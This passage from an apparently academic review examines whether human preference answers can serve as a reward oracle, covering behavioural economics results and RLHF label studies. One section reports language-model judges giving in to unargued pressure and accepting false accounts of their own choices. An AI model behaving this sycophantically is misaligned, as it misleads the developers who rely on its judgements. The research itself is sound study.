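Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by suggesting that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. On average the students priced safe bets 7 cents below their average payout and long shots $3.56 above it. In a second experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for each bet. Their prices for long shots fell to 4 cents below the average payout and reversals became less common, although 46 of the 66 still reversed more often in the predicted direction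 than in the other. An agent that asks for selling prices would therefore learn a different reward function from one that asks for buying prices.

In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. They answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last. Six reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with one student. He had chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 all three times, yet his final prices were 400 for the first bet and 550 for the second. By these answers he preferred the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to 500 points, and 500 points to the safe bet. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet, buy that back for 400, and keep 150 points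 each time.

The experimenters explained the inconsistency to 11 of these students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two refused. Most of this small group therefore accepted consistency as a standard, at least with an experimenter pressing them. But a student can become consistent by changing the choice or either price, and the standard does not determine which one to change.

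Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the effect among customers of a Las Vegas casino, so it is not confined to students. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then designed experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", which they reported in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They paid people according to their decisions and controlled for several other explanations. The reversals persisted, and were if anything more common with money at stake.

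A similar reversal occurs outside gambling. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while people who compared them side by side favoured the second. An agent that can ask for either a score or a comparison faces the same choice of method.

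All this evidence counts against the accuracy assumption, because if there is a fixed reward, at least one of the two answers must be wrong about it. The evidence counts against the existence assumption only if there is no fact about which answer is true.

### Wording that leaves the facts the same

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The programmes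 are the same in both versions, but 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second.

Each student saw only one version, so the experiment does not identify who would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least about half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording. Both descriptions are also true, so a rule against deceiving the manager would not stop an agent from choosing whichever one gets the answer it is looking for.

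The students answered a short questionnaire about an imaginary disease, so their choices had no consequences for them. But Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They also cite a study in which several hundred clinic patients made hypothetical choices between drug treatments. Most patients avoided risk when the descriptions mentioned gains, such as longer life, and accepted risk when the descriptions mentioned losses. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples of participants, found the disease effect again, though weaker than in the original.

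Some framing effects are plainly mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 other students saw the pairs already combined, all of them chose the better one. In another group, with smaller stakes and a chance of real payment, 60% still chose the worse pair when the decisions were not combined.

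The accuracy assumption fails for both the separate gambles and the disease problem. For the gambles, an oracle could reasonably return the corrected answer, because everyone who sees the combined gamble agrees on it. The disease problem has no clear candidate for an accurate answer. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who notice their two answers conflict would like to be consistent, but it is not obvious which answer they should give up.

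### Arbitrary starting points and orderly answers

Ariely and colleagues showed that orderly answers can have an arbitrary starting point, so a manager whose answers agree with one another may not be reporting a fixed reward. They offered 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

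Students whose digits were in the lowest fifth offered $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the highest fifth offered $56. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, so they knew which they liked better, even though they seemed not to know how much either was worth to them.

The students might have lacked information about the products, so the other experiments used experiences that people could sample first. In one, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them showed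 no sign of narrowing over the rounds.

In another experiment, the first question had more influence than later ones. People considered hypothetical payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to three different noises, one amount per noise, in rising or falling order, and named their own price after each. For the third noise, those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45, even though the first group had just considered 10 cents and the second group 90.

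The strength of the effect is in dispute. When Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the 10-cent and 50-cent experiment, they found a much weaker effect, too small to distinguish from chance in their sample. The size of the original effect may therefore be a poor guide to how far a starting number moves people in general.

Where the effect does occur, an agent that checks the manager's later answers against the first will find that they agree, and may wrongly conclude that it has measured a stable reward function. They agree because the manager is keeping the later answers consistent with the first, which came partly from the number in the agent's question. This is evidence against the existence assumption as well as the accuracy assumption, since there may have been no definite value before the agent asked.

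Ariely and colleagues found that the anchors made no detectable difference when people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as narrowly missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. It may therefore be safer to ask for a simple comparison than for a number. However, the office robot needs a number, because its threshold for acting alone depends on how many interruptions are as bad as one lost stack. The anchors easily shifted ratios of this kind. In the last experiment, 59 people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would listen for 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would listen for 162. If a manager's ratio doubled in the same way, from 20 to 40, the robot's threshold would rise from 95% to 97.5%.

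In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that even after sampling an experience, people sometimes have no settled sense of whether it is good or bad, let alone how much it is worth. The insensitivity to absolute amounts also appears in answers about public policy. *Coherent Arbitrariness* cites a survey in which people offered to pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them.

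### Swapped photographs

A robot might try to check an answer by repeating it back or by asking for reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested what happens when the answer repeated back is wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

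People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Even after counting what participants said in later interviews, the researchers estimated that people detected no more than 26% of the swaps. People were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked very different. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence and detail as choices they had made, and some of their reasons mentioned features that only the wrong face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

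Later work suggests that many people notice the swap but do not mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a computer version in which 41 people chose between colour photographs, with eight swaps each. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later revealed the swaps, participants could identify 84% of them, including about five in six of those they had not objected to. Their pupils also widened on swapped trials when they said nothing. Nine of the ten people who never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

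The result was weaker in a second experiment, which used faces, as the original study had. In it, 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, so some of the original effect may be real blindness. Social pressure also affects whether people report a swap. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

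Both explanations pose a similar problem for an agent that needs accurate answers. Suppose a robot misrecords a manager's "keep" as "clear" and reports, "You wanted these cleared." The manager may not notice, or may notice and assume the robot has its reasons. Either way, the manager's silence doesn't confirm the record, and neither does a fluent explanation. This matters for the authority assumption as well as the accuracy assumption, because the manager may let stand an answer they never gave.

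Most people care little about pictures of strangers, so they may not object when an experimenter swaps the pictures. But researchers have reported similar effects with moral attitudes and voting intentions, and have since tried the swap on people who label training data for AI systems.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

The stability assumption requires that asking about the reward doesn't change it. For decades, psychologists thought the free-choice experiment was simple evidence that asking does change it. In this experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel discomfort at having turned down something they like and relieve that discomfort by liking the item less.

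In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone's true liking for two albums is 8 and 6, but both get a 7 in the first round because ratings are noisy. If the person then chooses between them, they will probably pick the one they like more. In the second round, the ratings will on average be 8 and 6. The chosen album seems to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost one, but the choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed.

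Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed with a simulation that ratings can change after a choice even when preferences don't. Their simulated participants had fixed preferences, noisy ratings and a tendency to choose what they liked more. Across 10,000 runs, ratings of chosen and rejected items moved apart after difficult choices and hardly moved after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts this difference, and researchers had taken it as support for the theory.

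Chen and Risen also tested the objection on people. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* recounts that they compared the usual order with one in which people gave both ratings before they chose. A choice cannot affect earlier ratings, but the ratings moved apart just as far in both orders. If choosing had a real effect, it was too small to detect against the statistical effect.

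A better test separates the choice from any earlier liking. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a study by Sharot and colleagues in which people believed they were choosing between two options, but the procedure gave them no real choice, so the outcome could not reflect what they already liked. Their preferences still shifted towards the option they thought they had chosen. The swapped photographs provide another test. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, who reported that people's preferences changed after they received a false outcome. Chen and Risen's objection cannot easily explain a shift towards a face the person had turned down, since the original choice suggests they liked it less.

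Choosing probably does change preferences somewhat, but the older experiments cannot show by how much. The effect concerns choices between items that people like about equally. It would matter little to a manager with a strong wish about a stack of papers, but it could matter more when an agent asks about options on which the manager has barely any view, because asking might create the preference that the agent then records.

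### What lies beneath the answers

Plott's 1979 experiments failed to remove preference reversals, and he later developed an account that could accommodate them. In his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), he proposed that people have consistent preferences but must find out what they are. In his view, their first answers in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive, and practice, feedback and real incentives bring their answers closer to what they want.

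The best evidence for this comes from field experiments the economist John List ran at sports-card shows. In a study published in 2003, he gave people one of two collectibles at random and offered to exchange it for the other. If the gift has no effect on what people want, about half should accept. Ordinary collectors accepted only about a quarter of the time, but professional dealers accepted nearly half the time. Perhaps people who don't grow attached to things are more likely to become dealers. But List also found that collectors became readier to trade as they gained experience, which suggests some of the difference comes from learning.

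Markets can also reduce preference reversals. Cox and Grether (1996) studied these reversals with auctions in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, and Collins and James (2015) credit that work with reducing their frequency. But bidders also adjusted their bids in response to the market price, so they may have become more consistent by copying others.

Ariely and colleagues ran an auction in which small groups of students bid the payment they would require to hear an unpleasant noise, after considering a starting price of either 10 cents or $1. Over nine rounds, bids moved closer together within each group, but groups with different starting prices did not converge. The average payment was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the $1 groups. The bidding had produced agreement on a price that depended on the experimenters' starting price. To show that people are discovering a preference,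 an experiment has to show that they reach the same answer from different starting points. List's dealers came close to doing this, because the gift they were randomly given had little influence on what they ended up with.

If Plott is right, an oracle should return the answer the manager would give after enough practice with similar decisions. This is plausible for desks the robot tidies every day, where the manager soon finds out which papers were worth keeping. It is much less plausible for a decision someone makes once, such as choosing a programme against an epidemic.

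Paul Slovic, who helped discover these reversals, argued instead in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no stored value to look up, and build a preference while answering from whatever the question brings to mind. An oracle would then need the exact question as input, including its wording, its form and what came before it. It could return the manager's answer to that question, but if two questions produced different answers, there would be no further fact to decide between them. The results above fit this view well for prices and unfamiliar options, but less well for simple comparisons, such as the keyboard and the trackball, where people's answers were consistent whatever number they had seen first.

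Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people can choose between conflicting answers by asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" An oracle could report how satisfied the manager would be with each outcome. But they also observe that the way an outcome is described can affect how people experience it. The same setback may hurt more when described as a loss than as a sacrifice made for something worthwhile.

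Many economists hope to recover people's true preferences by removing their errors. In a 2016 paper on what they call preference purification, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this assumes a rational agent hidden inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychology distorts. They see no good reason to believe in such an agent. A cafeteria customer might choose cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, without making any mistake of fact or logic. Unlimited attention, memory and reasoning power would therefore not settle which dessert the customer truly prefers.

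Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns the difficulty of separating wishes from mistakes. Infante and colleagues go further, arguing that there may be no separate wishes to find. Removing errors works for Tversky and Kahneman's pair of gambles, where one answer is $10 worse whatever happens, but it gives no result for the cake or the disease problem. An oracle that returned a single reward in those cases would be supplying a preference that its designers created.

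Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed a way to proceed without deciding what lies beneath the choices. They keep only the rankings that hold in every situation, whatever the framing:

$$x \, P^* \, y \iff \text{the person never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available}$$

This rule removes circular rankings. The student in the betting experiment preferred the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to 500 points, and 500 points to the safe bet. If he also had to choose one of the three together, his choice would remove one of those rankings. For example, if he took the safe bet, he would have chosen it with 500 points available, so the 500 points would no longer rank above it. Bernheim and Rangel proved that the rule always removes circular rankings if the person chooses something from every set of options.

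Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves two outcomes unranked when a person's choice between them changes with the framing. If a manager agrees when a robot offers to "tidy" a stack but refuses when it offers to "throw away" the same stack, the rule does not rank removing the stack above or below leaving it. The more framings a researcher tries, the more rankings are likely to disappear. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow researchers to discard choices that people made under a clear misunderstanding, but researchers must judge what counts as one.

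Under their proposal, an oracle would sometimes have to reply that there is no ranking. Asking again could not resolve this, whereas it can reduce the uncertainty that oracle benchmarks test. The robot would incur its penalty and still have to decide what to do with the stack, using a rule such as "leave the papers where they are". The designers would have to choose that rule, because the manager's answers would not supply it.

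## How consistent the labels used to train language models are

In RLHF, human annotators score or compare a language model's responses. Their judgements, called labels, train a reward model to predict how people would rate new responses. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model takes the place of a true-reward oracle, so the language model is trained as if any errors the reward model learned from the labels were correct.

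AI developers rarely ask an annotator to judge the same response twice, so it is hard to tell a settled preference from a guess. Of two 2026 studies that looked for evidence, one searched existing datasets for near-repeats and the other secretly swapped annotators' choices.

### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-analysed two datasets in which individual annotators had scored very similar items. In PRISM, annotators scored models' responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts to an AI system were.

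To find similar prompts, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts and falls as their meanings diverge. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's scores.

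By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. But some annotators had good reason to give different scores. The PRISM search matched prompts but not responses, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different responses, and one may have been better. The rate also depends on which pairs are counted. In a wider search with the same cutoffs, 24,138 of 43,933 PRISM pairs (55%) were inconsistent.

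The 673 PluriHarms results come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. In four of these pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to a cat. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from annotators who rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

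The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged that the two prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 70.8% of results differed by 15 points or less, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | 15 points apart or less | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
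| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 24.2% |

Annotators were most consistent about the harmless prompts and least consistent about the dangerous ones, where a safety label matters most. One annotator rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. However, three pairs are a small sample, and a single researcher judged the prompts in each pair equivalent. Someone could reasonably argue that asking to ignore alarms sounds more reckless than asking to suppress an automatic shutdown.

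### Why people contradict themselves

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the annotator had scored the same model's response to the same prompt, word for word. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The annotator has no opinion but gives a score anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
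| Constructed preference | 14 | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The annotator misreads the response or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The annotator cares about the issue but has no firm view yet | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

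The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, and he concluded that they had no stable opinion to measure. Non-attitudes are evidence against the existence assumption because there is no reward for the label to record, while measurement artifacts are evidence only against the accuracy assumption, since the annotator may have a clear preference that the score doesn't reflect.

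The proportions in the table are not reliable estimates. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not think of any reason to care about the response, and they acknowledge that others might sort the cases differently. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They take this as a sign that their categories are meaningful, but they had sorted the cases partly by type of content. They also examined only inconsistent scores, so the 25 cases do not show how many labels in the whole dataset have no opinion behind them. How a model replies to "Hello" matters little, and only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics.

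Careless clicking could explain some of these results, especially the three scores for one greeting. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although someone can pass an attention check and still rush through a greeting. The cause matters because an agent that asks for help can get better answers from an inattentive manager by choosing a better moment, but not from a manager who has no opinion.

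Another objection is that better statistical models could handle the problem, for example by estimating a separate error rate for each annotator and each question. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist and are sometimes appropriate. If an annotator prefers one response in 75% of contexts, a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference. But they argue that the four types need different treatment. Developers should discard non-attitudes, rewrite misunderstood questions, and keep weak preferences, whereas a single noise model treats them all as more or less reliable measurements of the same quantity. They leave open whether sorting labels this way would produce a better reward model.

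### Errors that lean one way

Collecting more ratings reduces random error, but it cannot correct an error that pushes most answers the same way, as with the robot whose wording always draws a yes. If the wording of a prompt lowers its average harm rating from 55 to 42, and the cutoff is 50, more ratings will only make the researchers more confident in the wrong label.

The PluriHarms pairs include examples of both random and systematic inconsistency. More than a fifth of annotators gave the two app prompts ratings over 30 points apart, but some rated the first prompt higher and others the second, so the averages differ by only about 1 point. Rewording the reactor prompt lowered the average by 15 points. A designer could imitate the app ratings by adding random noise to an oracle, but imitating the reactor ratings would require an oracle whose answer depends on the wording.

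Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators also tend to rate prompts as less harmful. When they split the PluriHarms annotators into halves by consistency, the less consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average. They then simulated panels of five annotators, labelling a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results list 17 flipped prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Since removing the consistent annotators also flipped labels, some of the flips probably come from changing who is on the panel.

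This analysis also defines inconsistency differently, as how widely an annotator's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme compared with a random selection of that annotator's ratings. Suppose one annotator rates every question about self-harm near 90, while another gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a request for advice on making a home safer. The second annotator will usually count as less consistent because they distinguish between the requests. Removing such annotators would make the labels stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. The flips show that a safety label can depend on which annotators a developer keeps, not that the more permissive annotators were wrong.

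### Swapping annotators' choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the card trick that Johansson and colleagues had used with photographs of faces. Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to compare 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected response and asked the participant to explain the choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

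Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 never objected. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet.

Participants had already made their choices when the swap took place, and an ordinary labelling system would have stored those original choices, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong. It shows that people don't hold firmly to a choice once they have made it. Testing whether the choice itself was stable would require showing the same people the same pairs again later, which Wu leaves to future work.

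The explanations suggest that some participants remembered more than they let on. Language models sorted the explanations by content, and Wu checked the results.

| Participant's explanation | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

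Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that noticing the swap without objecting makes no practical difference, because a labelling system records only the label and would keep a wrong one. That is true when something has already changed the label, but normal labelling involves no swap. The result is more relevant to an agent that reads its record back to a manager for confirmation.

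Wu also found that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. These figures compare different people's judgments, so the disagreements include both mistakes and real differences in taste. Either way, a reward model trained on one person's label for each pair learns preferences that another person would often disagree with.

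### Language models as judges

AI developers can also use language models as judges in place of human annotators. Wu tested fifteen models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the fifteen models almost always noticed the error, accepting the false account at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. The error was easy to notice because each model's original explanation was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only a choice, with no explanation, four became significantly more likely to accept the false account. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly every error.

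Mild social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice, said the other response was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models tested without a coding error. Some willingness to reconsider is reasonable, but Wu had offered no argument. If one of these models replaced the manager in an oracle benchmark, an agent could get its preferred answer by stating that preference in the question.

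### Training on reversed labels

Wu's final experiment tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF, then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses halved with 16.3% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy in ranking held-out pairs, the usual quality check, hardly changed. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 with 30% reversed.

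A short calculation shows why. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and a fraction $s$ of labels is reversed at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random reversals pull this share towards one half, but it stays on the same side of one half until $s$ reaches 50%. With enough data, a reward model can still learn which response people prefer, although it will underestimate how strongly they prefer it. This underestimate may be harmless when a developer only needs a ranking, but the office robot has to weigh its rewards against the penalty for an interruption. If label errors halved the apparent penalty for losing a stack from 20 to 10, the robot's threshold for acting alone would fall from 95% to 90%, and it would sometimes act when it ought to ask.

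Errors in close calls did far more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward, both models lost nearly all of their signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. Real errors probably concentrate in close calls, where annotators find it hardest to decide. Wu's model judges were also more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference was weak.

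Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a model trained on the unaltered labels. When half the labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random, as expected from labels that contain no information. Yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

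Wu suggests that real labels could approach the damaging levels of error if many of them are unstable. Neither experiment can show this, because the swap experiment measures whether people notice a change and the reversed labels are errors that Wu created. The unaltered labels were also far from an oracle's. Wu estimates that 10–15% were already wrong, based on how often researchers disagreed with the annotators.

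### Experts judging research proposals

Most annotators are not experts in what they judge, so their labels might be less stable than experts' labels. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested expert judgement while building a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. For each of 45 research questions, four of the researchers scored three proposals from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

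Before these discussions, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68% for judgements marked as "strong" confidence, and to about 80% when the scores also differed by at least two points. Agreement on judgements with weak or medium confidence stayed near chance. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not help, so the discussion seems to have added more than a second opinion.

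The final benchmark contains 92 pairs that met these conditions, with limits on how often any proposal could appear. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would match its labels 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew each proposal's score separately from researchers outside the original discussion. The more usual calculation uses only pairs where the same outside researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with that person's taste.

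Suppose there is a correct answer for each pair, and two experts each get it wrong independently at the same rate $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.77$$

which gives an error rate of about 13%. This is close to the error rate of the manager who answers wrongly one time in ten.

The recorded discussions suggest that there is not always a correct answer. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify 129 disagreements, and attributed 17% mainly to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one being unaware of earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which future experiments might settle. But 21% came from researchers giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, and no experiment can show which weights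 are right. Anyone who builds a benchmark that treats one expert's weights as the answer is making the authority assumption on that expert's behalf.

In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which may be too little to form a considered opinion. More time might well raise agreement, but ten minutes is much longer than most people would spend answering a query from an agent that interrupts their work.

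### When a label can replace an oracle

A label comes closest to an oracle's answer when annotators understand the question the same way, already have a view, and can express it in the form the question allows. Ghafouri and colleagues think many ordinary labelling tasks meet these conditions, especially when one response is clearly better. The evidence broadly supports them. Annotators gave similar ratings to the harmless Goldman Sachs prompts 89% of the time, and experts agreed about 80% of the time when one of them was confident and saw a large difference in quality. These labels still contain errors, but developers can reduce the random ones by collecting several labels for each item.

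Annotators can label consistently and still measure something the developer did not intend. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own reading consistently. Detecting this requires comparing groups of annotators or interviewing them about how they understood the task.

Checking for consistency is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeats add $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. Such checks would be most useful for comparisons, which many reward models learn from. The re-analysis may overstate how unstable comparisons are, because PRISM and PluriHarms contain scores, and an annotator who changes a score by 20 points might still rank two responses in the same order.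 Wu's experiment did not repeat any comparisons.

Even if most labels are stable, the ones an agent requests may not be. An agent designed for minimal oversight handles the clear cases itself and asks a person about the rest. Some of these questions will be easy for the person, such as whether a manager still needs a particular stack of papers. Others will be close calls, where people have weak preferences or disagree with one another. As the agent gets better at predicting people's clear preferences, close calls will make up more of its questions, so the average label will be more reliable than the answers the agent receives.

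## The same methods tested with an oracle and with people

The most direct test of an oracle as a stand-in is to run the same method once with the oracle answering and once with people, then compare the resulting agents. Researchers have done this mainly in preference learning, where the oracle or a person chooses between two short video clips of the agent's behaviour and a reward model learns from the choices. The oracle in these experiments is usually a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the larger total. A person watching the same clips doesn't see the rewards and has only a description of the task.

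### Simulated robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, without showing the agents any reward. Contractors read a short description of each task and then compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers trained one agent per task on 700 human answers and others on 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher. They scored every agent by the task's true reward.

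This design shows how many scripted answers a human answer is worth. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient, so at worst 700 human answers were worth about 350 scripted ones. But human answers worked clearly better on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. People were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn more than the true reward's bonus for staying upright did.

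The researchers also tested seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers for each. Human answers usually worked about as well as the same number of scripted answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted answers. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers beat one trained on the true score. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so an untrained agent can learn little from the score, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

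Needing two human answers in place of one oracle answer would lower scores only slightly in many oracle benchmarks. If the office robot needed two questions instead of one to learn the manager's wish, its average over ten desks would fall from 69 to 68. But the two-to-one estimate is rough, because each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results average five runs for the robots and three for the games. One of the researchers also gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks.

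### When people teach a different goal

People may also teach a different goal from the one the designers wrote down, and asking them more questions won't necessarily correct that. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) found this in some of the nine games it tested. The agents first imitated an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. Agents with human teachers did about as well as those with a scripted teacher in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

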